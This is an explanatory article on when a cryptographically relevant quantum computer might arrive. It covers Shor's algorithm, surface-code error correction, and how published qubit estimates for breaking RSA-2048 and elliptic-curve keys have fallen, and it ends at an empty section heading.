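# Is useful quantum computing imminent? How forecasts of its timing have changed

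## What is a useful quantum computer, and what would count as "imminent"?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the quantum states of physical objects, such as single ions, neutral atoms or small superconducting circuits. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1981 that anyone who wants to simulate nature should build one. Interest spread well beyond physics in 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently. Much of the world's public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open network and sign their messages, is secure only while nobody can do that or a closely related calculation efficiently. No existing quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm on a key of the size used in practice.

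People have long been forecasting when a useful quantum computer will arrive. Their forecasts are hard to compare because the term has meant at least four different things, two of which already exist. Telling the four apart takes some knowledge of how quantum computers work and why they so often make errors.

### Qubits, gates and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. The square of an amplitude's size gives the probability of seeing that outcome when measuring the qubit, and the measurement erases the rest of the state. A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n bits, so the state of 300 qubits has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

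A quantum computer can in a sense try every answer at once, as popular accounts often say, but a measurement then returns one of those answers at random, which is no better than guessing. Its advantage comes from amplitudes, which, unlike probabilities, can be negative (or complex) and can therefore cancel. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives a small example. A gate (a basic operation on one or two qubits) turns the state 10 into an equal combination of 10 and 11. It does the same to the state 11, except that the amplitude of 11 is negative. If the gate is applied to either state alone, the result is 10 half the time. If it is applied to an equal combination of the two with opposite signs, the contributions to 10 are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so 10 never appears. This effect is called interference. A quantum algorithm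 is a sequence of gates in which the contributions to wrong answers mostly cancel and the contributions to right ones add up. Researchers know how to construct such sequences only for problems with the right mathematical structure.

Single-qubit gates and one kind of two-qubit gate are enough to build any quantum computation. Two-qubit gates are usually harder to perform well, so hardware groups advertise their two-qubit gate fidelity, the probability that the gate works correctly. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a 2025 conference talk by the Caltech physicist John Preskill, listed fidelities between 99.54% and 99.92% for leading machines.

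### Why one algorithm breaks both RSA and elliptic curves

A user of RSA, one of the two most common public-key systems, publishes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Shor's algorithm finds the primes from the period of a sequence. For N = 33, one such sequence is the remainders left when successive powers of 5 are divided by 33. It runs 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then repeats, so its period is 10. Half of that is 5, and the fifth power leaves a remainder of 23. The numbers on either side of 23 reveal the two primes, because 22 shares the factor 11 with 33 and 24 shares the factor 3.

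The trick works because 5^10 − 1 is a multiple of 33 and also equals (5^5 − 1)(5^5 + 1), so each prime factor of 33 must divide one of the two brackets. It fails if the period is odd or if both primes divide the second bracket. For a product of two odd primes, a random starting number succeeds at least half the time. David Mermin stressed in *What has quantum mechanics to do with factoring*, in Physics Today, that all of this is ordinary arithmetic. But for a 2048-bit N the period can have hundreds of digits, and no ordinary computer can step through a sequence that long.

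The quantum part finds the period without trying exponents one at a time. The machine puts one register of qubits into an equal superposition of all exponents from 0 up to some large number q, and computes the matching remainders in a second register. Exponents spaced one period apart share the same remainder. A quantum Fourier transform then spreads amplitude from every exponent a to every possible output c, rotating it by the fraction ac/q of a full turn. The contributions from exponents that share a remainder point in nearly the same direction and add when c is close to a multiple of q divided by the period, but point in all directions and cancel elsewhere. Shor plots the case of period 10 and q = 256, in which the output very probably falls near a multiple of 25.6. If the machine returns 77, the fraction 77/256 is very close to 3/10, whose denominator is the period. An output of 51 would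 suggest 1/5 instead, so the user would test small multiples of 5 or run the machine again.

In *Shor, I'll do it*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the same step without the mathematics. He imagines a man who wakes every 26 hours in a room full of clocks, each of which takes a different number of hours to go round. Each clock has a pin under it, and every time the man wakes, he moves each pin an inch in the direction its clock's hand is pointing. Most pins wander and come back. The pin under the 26-hour clock moves the same way every time, so it ends up farthest from where it started and shows how often he wakes.

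Elliptic-curve systems, the other common family, depend on the discrete logarithm problem instead of factoring. The problem is to find a secret number r, given g and x, such that g multiplied by itself r times gives x. Shor's paper solves this as well, by computing g^a · x^(−b) for all pairs (a, b) in superposition. The result stays the same when a increases by r and b increases by 1, so it repeats along a direction that encodes r, and a Fourier transform on both registers recovers r. The same method works on elliptic curves, where the operation is a kind of addition of points, because the points form an abelian group, meaning that the order of the additions makes no difference. When a reader asked whether Bitcoin's elliptic curves were safe because they don't involve factoring, Aaronson answered in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025) that Shor's algorithm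 breaks them completely, since it works for any abelian group. The leading replacements rely on problems about lattices and error-correcting codes, for which nobody has found a comparable shortcut.

Breaking RSA-2048, the version with a 2048-bit N, would take far fewer operations on a quantum computer than on a classical one. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, put the best classical attack at about 2^112 operations. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that the quantum attack would take about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, or roughly 2^33. A Toffoli gate is a three-qubit operation, and the number of them serves as a measure of a quantum computation's length. Most of the numbers in the example below come from Gidney's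 paper.

### Errors, and what it costs to correct them

Billions of gates are far more than any hardware can run reliably without error correction. If each gate works 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them work is 37% for a thousand gates and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. Preskill said that the machines of 2025 could perform thousands of two-qubit operations, and that a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions. Better components alone are unlikely to close that gap.

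Ordinary computers deal with errors by keeping copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, as Shor noted, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys the superposition. In 1995 and 1996, physicists got around both problems by spreading the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits (the actual ions or circuits). They measure only joint properties of small groups, such as whether an even or odd number of neighbours have flipped. These check measurements expose errors without revealing the information the qubits hold.

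The best-studied scheme is the surface code, which needs connections only between neighbours on a flat grid. A patch of distance d has d² data qubits, with another d² − 1 qubits among them that carry out the checks. Two types of check alternate in a checkerboard pattern, one to detect a swap of a qubit's 0 and 1, the other to detect a flip of the sign between its amplitudes. An isolated error changes the results of the checks next to it. Because the checks are themselves unreliable, the machine repeats them all in rounds. It passes the results to a decoder, a program on an ordinary computer that works out the most likely set of errors.

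Different sets of errors can produce the same check results, so the decoder may choose the wrong set. If the real errors and the mistaken correction together form an unbroken chain from one side of the patch to the other, the logical qubit changes value and no check detects it. The distance d is the length of the shortest such chain. *X-Z Round Scheduling for the Surface Code with Defects under Biased Noise* (2026) states that a patch can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors. A distance-25 patch can therefore correct any 12 errors.

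Whether a larger patch reduces logical errors depends on two opposing effects, which Preskill describes in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021). A larger patch can fail only along longer chains of qubits, each of which needs more errors and is therefore less likely to fail, but it also contains more possible chains. The number of chains of length L grows no faster than about 3^L. The decoder goes wrong along a given chain only if errors have struck at least half its qubits, which has a probability of at most 2^L · p^(L/2), where p is the physical error rate. Multiplying these bounds gives (36p)^(L/2). If p is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, this shrinks as L grows, so a large enough patch can make logical errors as rare as needed.

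That figure assumes the checks never fail. The threshold, below which enlarging the code helps, is a lower physical error rate when the checks are faulty. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) estimates it at 0.7–0.8% from simulations, and other published values go up to 1.1%, depending on the noise and the decoder. At physical error rates of 3% and above, patches of every size did no better than chance.

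Engineers commonly round the threshold, p_th, to 1% and use a rule of thumb that appears in *Space and Time Cost of Continuous Rotations in Surface Codes* (2025) among many other papers:

logical error per round ≈ 0.1 × (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Each logical qubit takes about 2d² physical qubits. The rule gives these values for two physical error rates, both below the threshold:

| Distance d | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical error per round if p = 0.1% | Logical error per round if p = 0.5% |
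|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 7 | 98 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 15 | 450 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,560 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 82,000 |

At p = 0.1%, the ratio p / p_th is one tenth, so increasing the distance by two reduces the error rate tenfold. A distance of 25 gives an error rate of 0.1 × (0.1)^13, or 10^-14, and requires 1,250 physical qubits.

At a logical error rate of 10^-14, the computation Gidney describes would finish without a logical error about half the time. An engineer can estimate the chance of failure by multiplying the number of logical qubits, the number of rounds and the logical error rate. Gidney allows for up to 1,600 logical qubits, including working space, in a 12-hour run at a million rounds per second, which gives about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for a logical error. He aims for an error rate of 10^-15, which raises the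 chance of an error-free run to 93%, and his more detailed projection reaches that error rate at distance 25.

The algorithm uses about 1,400 logical qubits, which at 1,250 physical qubits each would require 1.75 million physical qubits for storage alone. Producing the specially prepared states that Toffoli gates need takes additional space on the chip, as do the lanes along which logical qubits interact. Gidney's 2025 total is nevertheless below 1.75 million, at just under 900,000, largely because he packs idle logical qubits more densely. Earlier versions of the attack used more logical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) uses a little over three for every bit of N, or about 6,200. At 1,250 physical qubits each, storage alone would require nearly eight million, and the paper's full estimate was 20 million.

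The rule of thumb uses a single number, p, to cover every kind of fault, including those that occur while qubits are measured or sit idle, so a chip announced with a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.9% does not necessarily have p = 0.1%. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) measured how logical errors fell with distance on a 105-qubit chip. Increasing the distance by two made them 2.14 times rarer, compared with ten times in the table's third column. The chip was below the threshold, but near the right-hand column. If that ratio held at every size, a logical error rate of 10^-14 would require a distance of about 75 and some 11,000 physical qubits for each logical one. The rule also assumes that errors are roughly independent, but Google's chips had bursts of correlated errors about once an hour, whose cause the team had not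 identified.

### Four events that share a name

In his December 2025 post, Aaronson wrote that he had begun to take more seriously company roadmaps that point to 2028 or 2029. "Imminent" in this debate therefore means roughly "before 2030", and whether the word is justified depends on which event the forecast is about.

The most modest event, a logical qubit that works better than the physical qubits inside it, has already happened. The distance-7 qubit in Google Quantum AI's experiment kept its state for 291 microseconds, against 119 for the best of its physical qubits, but it was only a memory and did no computing. Performance has improved a good deal since. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, a trapped-ion machine from Quantinuum. That is five in a million, still far above one in 10^15, even if the two rates count different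 units of work.

A small fault-tolerant computation is a larger step, because logical qubits must interact while the machine keeps correcting them. The decoder must also keep up, because some later gates depend on its results. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) describes an example that Quantinuum announced on 2 December 2026. The program had seven points at which the Helios machine had to wait for the decoder before selecting the next operation, which made 128 possible paths. In a separate benchmark on the same machine, the logical error was 0.719% per layer of operations. At that rate, a computation a hundred layers deep would fail about half the time.

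Announcements at this stage tend to lead with the number of logical qubits, which is a poor guide to progress. Infleqtion reported 30 of them in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code has distance 2. By the (d − 1)/2 rule, such a code cannot correct errors. It can only detect them, and the usual remedy is then to discard the run. IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits in a computation with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of the more resource-intensive T gates, according to Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*. That is a twentieth of the logical qubits that Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 requires, but less than a millionth of the resource-intensive gates, since each of the attack's nine or so runs involves some 700 million Toffolis.

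The next milestone is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), a machine that can break public-key systems in actual use, such as RSA-2048 or 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC-256). The definition doesn't specify a speed, so a machine that takes five days to break each key qualifies, as does one that takes minutes, though the faster machine could attack far more targets. Nobody has announced a machine that is close to doing either.

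The last event is a machine that repays its cost on scientific or commercial problems. It might not arrive together with the CRQC, as Shor himself saw, though people often assume it will. He observed that factoring and discrete logarithms are of little use outside cryptography, and that if quantum computers never did anything else, they would be special-purpose devices for defeating it. Aaronson thinks the list of main uses has changed little in 25 years: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking codes, and eventually some modest gains in areas such as optimisation. A chemistry simulation valuable enough to pay for the machine might need less hardware than an attack on RSA, in which case this event would come first. It might also never happen, if ordinary computers keep improving at the same tasks. Beating a supercomputer is too weak a test of usefulness because researchers can choose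 a task for its difficulty, as they did in the IBM and Chicago experiment, where nobody had a practical need for the answer.

Craig Gidney has made very different forecasts about two events by 2030. In his July 2025 paper, he recommended retiring vulnerable cryptography after 2030, but said this was not because he expected sufficiently large quantum computers to exist by then. He gave no probability. Five months later, in a comment under Aaronson's post, he put the chance above 90% that at least one group would reach an error rate of 10^-12 per basic logical operation before 2030. At that level, he would declare victory over those who doubt that error correction works at scale. The two statements are compatible because the events require very different numbers of qubits. By the rule of thumb, one logical qubit with an error of 10^-12 per round takes about 900 physical qubits, so a laboratory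 might demonstrate such an operation with a few thousand, whereas his attack on RSA-2048 needs about 900,000.

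## How large a machine would break today's encryption, and why has the estimate fallen?

In October 2026 a group of engineers published a design that would break RSA-2048 in about three days with 22,593 physical qubits. The standard estimate in 2019 was 20 million, and around 2012 it was about a billion. These are all resource estimates for machines nobody has built. They fell because researchers found more efficient ways to run Shor's algorithm and, more recently, because researchers assumed different hardware.

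A resource estimate starts with a logical circuit, which fixes the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates. The researcher then assumes a physical error rate, a connectivity (which qubits can interact directly), a cycle time (how long one round of error checks takes), and a reaction time (how long the control system needs to interpret a measurement and choose the next operation). The circuit and these assumptions determine the number of physical qubits and the runtime, and changing one assumption can change the estimate almost a hundredfold.

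### The estimates in order

In 2010 the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits, according to Xue and Covey's *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). In May 2019 Gidney and Ekerå reduced it to 20 million, with a runtime of eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits connected to their nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per gate, a cycle time of one microsecond and a reaction time of ten microseconds. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, with a longer runtime of about five days. He kept all of the 2019 assumptions, so the two estimates can be compared directly.

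The 2026 estimates differ from earlier ones mostly in their assumptions. In February, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. It assumes the same error rate and cycle time as Gidney's design but replaces the surface code with qLDPC codes, which encode more logical qubits in the same number of physical qubits but need longer connections between them.

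Two estimates for ECC-256 followed in March. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, again assumed the surface code on a grid and estimated fewer than 500,000 qubits and 18 to 23 minutes. The team, mostly from Google, withheld its circuits but published a cryptographic proof that they exist. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, designed a machine made of neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that distant qubits can interact. The team, from Caltech and the company Oratomic, estimated 264 days with 11,961 atoms, or 10 days with about 26,000. The machine's cycle time is a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in Google's design.

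In May, Xue and Covey studied a hypothetical atomic machine of half a million qubits, divided into six processors and a memory. They found that the attack would take only about 10% longer than on a single large module if the links between modules delivered 100,000 entangled pairs a second. They cautioned that the study was not meant to predict the exact resources the attack would require.

The October design comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that develops "cat qubits", superconducting circuits built to make one kind of error very rare. Unlike most such estimates, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assigns the physical qubits to places on a chip and schedules their main operations. It also compares older estimates by multiplying the number of qubits by the running time in days. The earliest surface-code designs needed about ten billion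 qubit-days, equivalent to a billion qubits running for about ten days.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Runtime | Error rate | Cycle time | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-code papers, about 2012 | RSA-2048 | about 1 billion | about 10 days | similar to 2019 | similar to 2019 | grid |
| Gidney and Ekerå, May 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 µs | grid |
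| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | 0.1% | 1 µs | grid |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% | 1 µs | longer links, ten per qubit |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1% | 1 µs | grid |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | ECC-256 | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% | 1 ms | movable atoms |
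| Cain and colleagues, faster version | ECC-256 | about 26,000 | 10 days | about 0.1% | 1 ms | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, faster version | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | about 0.1% | 1 ms | movable atoms |
| Xue and Covey, May 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 500,000 | about 10% longer than in one module | 0.1% | about 1 ms | movable atoms, linked modules |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05%, one kind of error only | 1 µs | two-layer chip |
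| Pappalardo and colleagues, faster version | RSA-2048 | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | 0.05%, one kind of error only | 1 µs | two-layer chip |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, rough upper bound | ECC-256 | 29,588 | about 1 hour | 0.05%, one kind of error only | 1 µs | two-layer chip |

The best-known reduction looks smaller when measured in qubit-days. The 2019 machine would use 20 million qubits for a third of a day, or 6.7 million qubit-days. Gidney's 2025 machine would use about 900,000 qubits for five days, or 4.5 million qubit-days. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 22, but the runtime grew by a factor of 15, so the total fell by only about a third. The number of qubits still matters more for forecasting when the first CRQC will exist, because a laboratory can wait five days far more easily than it can build 19 million extra qubits.

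### Where the savings came from

Each total is the number of logical qubits the algorithm needs multiplied by the number of physical qubits the machine devotes to each, counting the space for gates. The 2019 design had about 6,200 logical qubits and 3,200 physical qubits for each. Gidney's 2025 design has about 1,400 and 640. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, likewise attributes a factor of about four in the reduction from the 2019 design to Gidney's to better logical circuits, and the rest to the physical implementation. The cat-qubit design has 1,433 logical qubits, slightly more than Gidney's, but only 16 physical qubits for each. The further reductions for RSA-2048 since 2025 have come from new codes and hardware assumptions, while the number of logical qubits has stayed almost the same.

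The most compact methods for factoring an n-bit number once needed 1.5n logical qubits. Researchers widely assumed that at least n were necessary, since arithmetic on n-bit numbers seemed to require an n-qubit register. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer than n by working with remainders.

Multiplying 17 by 23 shows the idea. The number 17 leaves remainders of 3, 6 and 4 when divided by 7, 11 and 13, and 23 leaves 2, 1 and 10. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The product, 391, is the only number below 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) that leaves those three remainders. Each remainder fits in four bits, while 391 needs nine.

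Gidney's version uses about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each. The machine handles one prime at a time in a small workspace, adds that prime's contribution to a running total and reuses the space. It keeps only the leading 33 bits of the total, so the result is approximate. Shor's algorithm can still find the period as long as the machine never measures the digits that the approximation makes unreliable. The exponent takes up 1,280 qubits and everything else takes up about 130.

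This method at first required far too many gates. Chevignard's team cut the number of logical qubits sixfold but needed two trillion Toffoli gates, compared with three billion in 2019. Gidney reduced the gate count to 6.5 billion, partly by using tables of precomputed values to process six bits of the exponent at a time.

**Magic states.** Error-correcting codes usually don't let a machine perform Toffoli gates directly, so these gates use up specially prepared qubits called magic states. The standard way to make them is distillation, which turns several noisy copies into fewer, cleaner ones. Each distillation factory in the 2019 design covered a 15-by-8 grid of surface-code patches. In 2024 Gidney and two colleagues published a first stage that uses fewer resources, called cultivation, which grows a magic state inside a single patch and checks it along the way.

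Cultivated states have an error rate of about 10^-7. One round of distillation then turns eight of them into a state for a Toffoli gate, with an error rate of 28 × (10^-7)², or about 3 in 10 trillion. That is low enough for 6.5 billion gates. The new factory covers 3 by 4 patches, a tenth of the old area.

Most logical qubits are idle at any moment. Gidney stores 1,280 of them in "yoked" surface codes, which add parity checks across groups of patches so that each patch can be smaller. A yoked logical qubit takes 430 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an ordinary one. The machine then needs about 550,000 physical qubits for storage, 177,000 for active data, and 170,000 for the factories and workspace, for a total of just under 900,000.

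High-rate qLDPC codes store logical qubits much more densely than the surface code. One of the codes in Cain and colleagues' design stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 data qubits, or fewer than four for each. A surface-code patch with the same nominal distance of 20 uses 400 data qubits to store one. Each check in a qLDPC code still involves only a few qubits, but they may be far apart, so the hardware needs long connections. Operating on one logical qubit is also hard when it shares a block with a thousand others. Cain and colleagues' design moves the logical qubits it needs into a smaller processing block and back, which takes time.

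Cat qubits reduce the overhead of error correction by making one type of error rare. Most qubits suffer both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change a sign in the quantum state. Adding photons to a cat qubit's circuit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, a simpler code that corrects only phase flips is sufficient.

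**Elliptic curves.** Breaking ECC-256 takes a smaller quantum computation than breaking RSA-2048 because its keys are much shorter, though both are about equally hard for ordinary computers to break. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites a 2017 circuit with about 2,330 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, and a 2022 estimate that breaking a key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. The earlier circuit with the fewest gates needed about 200 million Toffolis. Of Babbush and colleagues' two circuits, one needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffolis, and the other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffolis.

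Almost all of the work consists of 28 additions of points on the curve, so researchers have concentrated on reducing the qubits and gates needed for one addition. Schrottenloher published circuits in June that need slightly more qubits than Google's undisclosed ones but fewer gates, about 73 million Toffolis in the compact version and 58 million in the other. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, competed to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffolis for one addition. By 26 July they had reduced this product by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion, compared with 2.99 billion for Google's circuit. The contest's task was somewhat easier because one of the two points is known in advance, but a version suited to the full algorithm still scores 1.96 billion.

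By November, the table of published designs in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) included one from the firm Initio Intelligence with 1,380 logical qubits and 28 million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues allow 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, which is a reaction time of ten microseconds plus 50%. At that pace, 70 million gates take 18 minutes, and 28 million would take seven.

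These improvements reduce the number of steps in the attack much more than the number of physical qubits it needs. An attack with a tenth as many steps can tolerate ten times the logical error rate per step. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, that lowers the surface-code distance by only two, for example from 25 to 23, which saves about 15% of the physical qubits.

### Trading qubits for time

With the cat-qubit design, ten times as many qubits could make the attack almost ten times faster. Breaking RSA-2048 takes an average of 9.6 runs of 7.84 hours each, which a single machine of 22,593 qubits would complete one after another in 3.14 days. Since the runs are independent, ten such machines, with 225,930 qubits in total, could do them at the same time and finish in about eight hours.

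Pappalardo and colleagues' fastest version needs 610,530 qubits and takes 1.25 hours. Finishing in that time also requires each run to be at least six times faster, with more of its operations done in parallel. They extrapolated this version from the smaller one and did not lay it out in the same detail.

Reducing the number of qubits soon stops being worthwhile. The most compact version of the design needs 21,188 qubits, 6% fewer than the main version, but takes 8.08 days, more than twice as long. The saving is small because most of the remaining qubits store data. A designer can remove magic-state factories and accept a slower supply, but the machine still has to store the exponent for the whole run.

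The same trade explains why the smallest atomic machines would take so long to run. In the design with 11,961 atoms, a Toffoli gate takes about 253 cycles of a millisecond each, including the time to move logical qubits in and out of the processing block. Ninety million of these gates in sequence take 264 days. For RSA-2048, Cain and colleagues' similar machine of 13,255 atoms would take 133 cycles per Toffoli gate, so the 6.5 billion gates in Gidney's circuit would take about 27 years. The faster versions perform many Toffoli gates at once, 130 for ECC-256 and 1,160 for RSA-2048. "As few as 10,000 qubits" is therefore a fair description of how small the machine could be, but a machine that small would take too long to be a practical way to break RSA-2048.

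### Why the number of qubits is not enough

Webster and colleagues calculated how many qubits their design would need at two cycle times. With microsecond cycles, fewer than 100,000 qubits would break RSA-2048 in a month. With millisecond cycles and the same error rate, breaking it in a month would take 9.5 million. Lowering the error rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would reduce that to 2.7 million. A machine with 100,000 slow qubits is therefore a much smaller threat than one with 100,000 fast qubits.

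Magic states are one reason a machine with slower cycles needs more qubits. According to Babbush and colleagues, breaking ECC-256 in nine minutes takes about half a million magic states a second, and each state occupies 50,000 qubits for one cycle, or fewer qubits for more cycles. Supplying states at that rate takes 25,000 qubits if a cycle lasts one microsecond, and 2.5 million if it lasts 100 microseconds.

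A machine's speed also affects which keys an attacker can break. About half of the computation for ECC-256 depends only on the curve, so a fast machine could do that part in advance and find the private key about nine minutes after seeing the public one. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so such a machine might steal the money before then. A machine that needs ten days could attack only keys that stay exposed for longer than that.

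Each of the smaller designs also depends on something that nobody has demonstrated:

- *Connections.* A qubit on Google's grid has four neighbours. Babbush and colleagues point out that one family of qLDPC codes needs seven connections per qubit, some of them long, which nobody has yet shown in actual superconducting devices. The Pinnacle design needs ten. Such chips might be harder to make with low error rates than a larger but simpler grid.
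- *Cycle times.* The atomic experiment that Cain and colleagues build on took several milliseconds per cycle, on a much smaller system. Their design needs one millisecond with more than 10,000 atoms.
- *Parallel operations.* Their faster versions rely on parallel measurements of logical qubits in a qLDPC block. Researchers have constructed hundreds of these on paper, but have simulated the error rates for only about ten at a time.
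- *Decoders.* Xue and Covey put the decoding time for qLDPC codes at 30 to 100 milliseconds. One logical measurement in Cain and colleagues' design takes about 13 milliseconds, so a decoder that slow would hold up the computation.
- *Bit-flip lifetimes.* The design with 22,593 cat qubits assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were only an hour, an extra layer of correction would raise the total to about 45,000.

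The last item is encouraging for cat qubits, because a lifetime a million times shorter only doubles the size of the machine. Doubling the rate of phase flips, a more ordinary weakness, also has a modest effect. The design then needs 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days. Errors in the other assumptions would matter more. In particular, the error rates of the largest qLDPC blocks are extrapolated. Failures at physical error rates of 0.1% and below are too rare to simulate, so Cain and colleagues simulated the codes at higher rates and extended the curve.

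Most of these teams also work for companies with an interest in the hardware or codes they analyse. Babbush and colleagues consider half a million qubits on a grid better understood, and probably easier to build, than fewer than 100,000 with the connections Pinnacle requires. Google builds its qubits in grids, so its researchers have a stake in that judgement. The judgement is still sound, because their design needs many more qubits of a kind that already exists, whereas Pinnacle needs qubits with connections that do not exist. The easier path depends on how fast each kind of hardware improves, which can't be determined from resource estimates.

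### How much further can the estimates fall?

However good the error correction is, a machine needs at least one physical qubit for each logical qubit. For RSA-2048, the best known methods keep an exponent of just over 1,024 bits, slightly more than half the key's length, in memory throughout. Gidney's circuit uses about 1,400 logical qubits, so refining this approach could reduce that number by less than a third. A new approach might reduce it further. Until 2024, it was widely believed that breaking an n-bit key required at least n qubits.

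The corresponding limit for ECC-256 is less clear. A point on the curve has two 256-bit coordinates, and adding points takes extra working space. One published design needs only 835 logical qubits, but it uses about two billion Toffoli gates, roughly 70 times as many as the fastest circuits. The contest later produced a circuit that performs a single point addition with 813 logical qubits. Nobody has proved that either qubit count is close to the minimum.

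Guang and colleagues proved a limit on a different saving, splitting one long run into many short ones. A run with D exponent bits tries a range of 2^D exponent values in superposition. On a curve with 2^256 points, it can reveal at most log₂(1 + 2^(D−256)) bits of the key. That is about four bits at D = 260, but about a thousandth of a bit at D = 246. Runs therefore can't usefully be much shorter than 256 exponent bits, compared with 466 in the design Guang and colleagues started from.

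If the total work may grow at most tenfold, splitting the computation into separate runs can by itself make the largest run at most 1.86 times smaller, measured as logical qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates. Guang and colleagues achieved a factor of 3.87 by also using more efficient arithmetic, with 102 runs of 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates each. In practice, the theorem matters for reliability, because a smaller run can tolerate more frequent logical errors. It does not set a minimum number of qubits, since the machine measures and reuses the exponent qubits during each run.

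There is more room to reduce the number of physical qubits per logical qubit, but the atomic designs have already achieved much of that reduction. Cain and colleagues' machine uses 11,961 atoms for about 1,200 logical qubits, or about ten atoms for each, so even perfect qubits that needed no error correction would make it only about ten times smaller. The team expects denser codes to reduce the number of atoms by perhaps another factor of two, and says that much larger reductions would probably require better algorithms and lower physical error rates. It thinks the runtime could fall further, by more than a factor of ten.

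The surface-code grid still needs several hundred physical qubits for each logical qubit, but Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the total number of physical qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Such judgements have often been wrong, and he himself quoted the cryptographers' saying that attacks always get better. But no later estimate in the table contradicts him, because all the smaller ones for RSA-2048 changed those assumptions.

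### What a smaller estimate is worth in years

A lower estimate brings the date of a CRQC closer even if the hardware doesn't improve. Suppose the number of qubits in the best machines doubles at a steady rate, once every 1 to 2.5 years. A tenfold lower estimate then saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which take between 3.3 and 8.3 years. Gidney's 22-fold reduction saves about 4.5 doublings, or between 4.5 and 11 years.

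Over the long run, better theory has narrowed the gap between the qubits needed and the qubits available about as fast as hardware growth at these rates would. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 on a surface-code grid halved about ten times between the early 2010s and 2025, or once every 15 to 18 months. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth in qubits towards a fixed target of a billion would have left out these reductions and predicted a date much too late.

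Extrapolating both trends could produce the opposite mistake. If Gidney is right that the number of qubits needed on the grid can fall by less than another factor of ten, further reductions there would bring the date forward by at most 3.3 to 8.3 years. Switching to another kind of hardware can save more time, but only if that hardware is equally advanced. The cat-qubit design needs 40 times fewer qubits than Gidney's, which would save between 5 and 13 years if cat qubits were as numerous as ordinary superconducting ones, increased in number as quickly and already had the necessary lifetimes. Any years spent catching up would reduce that saving.

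## How far has the hardware come?

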